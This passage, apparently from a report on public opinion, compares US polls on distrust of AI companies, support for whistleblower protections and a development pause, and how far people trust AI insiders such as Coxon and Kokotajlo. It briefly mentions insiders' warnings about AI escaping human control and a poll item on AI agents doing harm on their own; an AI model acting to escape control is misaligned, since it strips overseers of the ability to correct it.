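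| June–July 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI will affect the country negatively | 41 | 36 |
| November 2025 | Demand Progress | Distrust AI companies to prioritize safety | 78 | 58 |
| September 2026 | Common Dreams | Support the pause and ban | 72 | 63 |
| June 2026 | AI Policy Institute | Support the AI Whistleblower Protection Act | 68 | 70 |

The parties differ least on protection for whistleblowers. The question's wording may have narrowed the gap, because it described the bill as bipartisan and named a Republican and a Democratic senator who introduced it. People who support a protective law may still oppose a particular whistleblower, as many Republicans did in the Ukraine case.

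Polls differ on whether older or younger adults worry more about AI. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 73 percent of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41 percent of those under 35. In Annenberg's summer survey, 47 percent of adults under 30 expected AI to affect the country negatively, as did 30 percent of those aged 65 and over. The questions differ, and Annenberg has the better sample because it recruited people at random, while the institute used volunteers from online panels. Young adults were Snowden's strongest supporters, but these results give no clear reason to expect them to be the strongest supporters of AI insiders too.

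### Distrust of AI companies

AI companies had lost much of the public's trust before most of the insiders spoke out. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) found in May 2024 that 66 percent of likely California voters did not trust AI companies to focus adequately on safety. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) describes a more recent Reuters/Ipsos poll in which nearly three in four Americans said technology companies were doing too little to prevent harm.

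Many people also suspect AI companies' motives for proposing regulations. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 adults, which Verasight funded itself. When asked about regulations proposed by AI companies, 43 percent said they were mainly meant to benefit the companies, 9 percent said they were mainly meant to protect the public, 15 percent saw both motives equally, and 33 percent were unsure.

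This distrust could help or hurt an insider. People who think AI companies hide risks may welcome an employee who contradicts them. But the companies' leaders also warn of catastrophe, and Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026) says critics see these warnings as hypocrisy or "fear-based marketing" while the companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on faster development. Coxon's resignation met the same suspicion.

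Public trust in an AI insider might depend heavily on whether people see that person as part of the industry. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025. Leodex's *64% of Americans Fear AI Job Loss, Only 15% Trust AI Companies* reports that 15 percent of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI, while 43 percent trusted independent experts. Anthropic had no obvious reason to exaggerate distrust of its own industry. People could see a researcher who has just resigned as either a newly independent expert or a company employee, and Anthropic did not ask which.

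### Why fear of AI is not trust in an insider

Quinnipiac's results show that people can share a fear without trusting those who voice it. In its September poll, 74 percent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 73 percent were concerned about human survival, so at least 47 percent must have held both views. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which most Americans accepted AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. People may have reached that view through films, the news or their own experience of AI, so their agreement with an insider does not show that the insider persuaded them.

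Not everyone who fears AI fears the same things as the insiders. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 percent about AI agents doing harm on their own. Coxon and Kokotajlo warned mainly about AI that escapes human control. A respondent who worries about criminals using AI could answer "very concerned" and still find the insiders' forecasts far-fetched.

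People can also accept a warning but reject the proposed remedy. Coxon suggested a temporary ban on improving AI, and support for such a ban depends heavily on the alternative. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, voters preferred a temporary ban on more powerful systems to no regulation by 63 to 17 percent, but they preferred mandatory safety measures to a ban by 66 to 21 percent. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

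Even people who believe the most extreme warnings may do little about them. In Jain's poll, 25 percent of voters thought extinction from AI was likely but did not name AI among their two most important issues, while only about 2 percent thought it likely and did name AI. AI ranked last among 13 issues in a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, according to *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026). A new organization launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed, sponsored that poll and is unlikely to have wanted AI to rank so low.

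Support for legal protection is just as weak a guide to what people think of a particular person. Someone who wants a law against firing AI researchers who speak out might still think that Coxon was sincere but wrong, or right but eager for fame, and none of the polls would show the difference.

In an experiment, pollsters could give randomly assigned groups the same warning, attributed to a researcher who had resigned, one who had stayed, a chief executive or a university scientist. To separate trust in the messenger from fear of AI, they would have to ask participants how likely the danger was, how honest the speaker seemed and whether speaking out was right. They would also have to measure how worried participants were beforehand, because people who already expect a disaster may believe almost anyone who predicts one.
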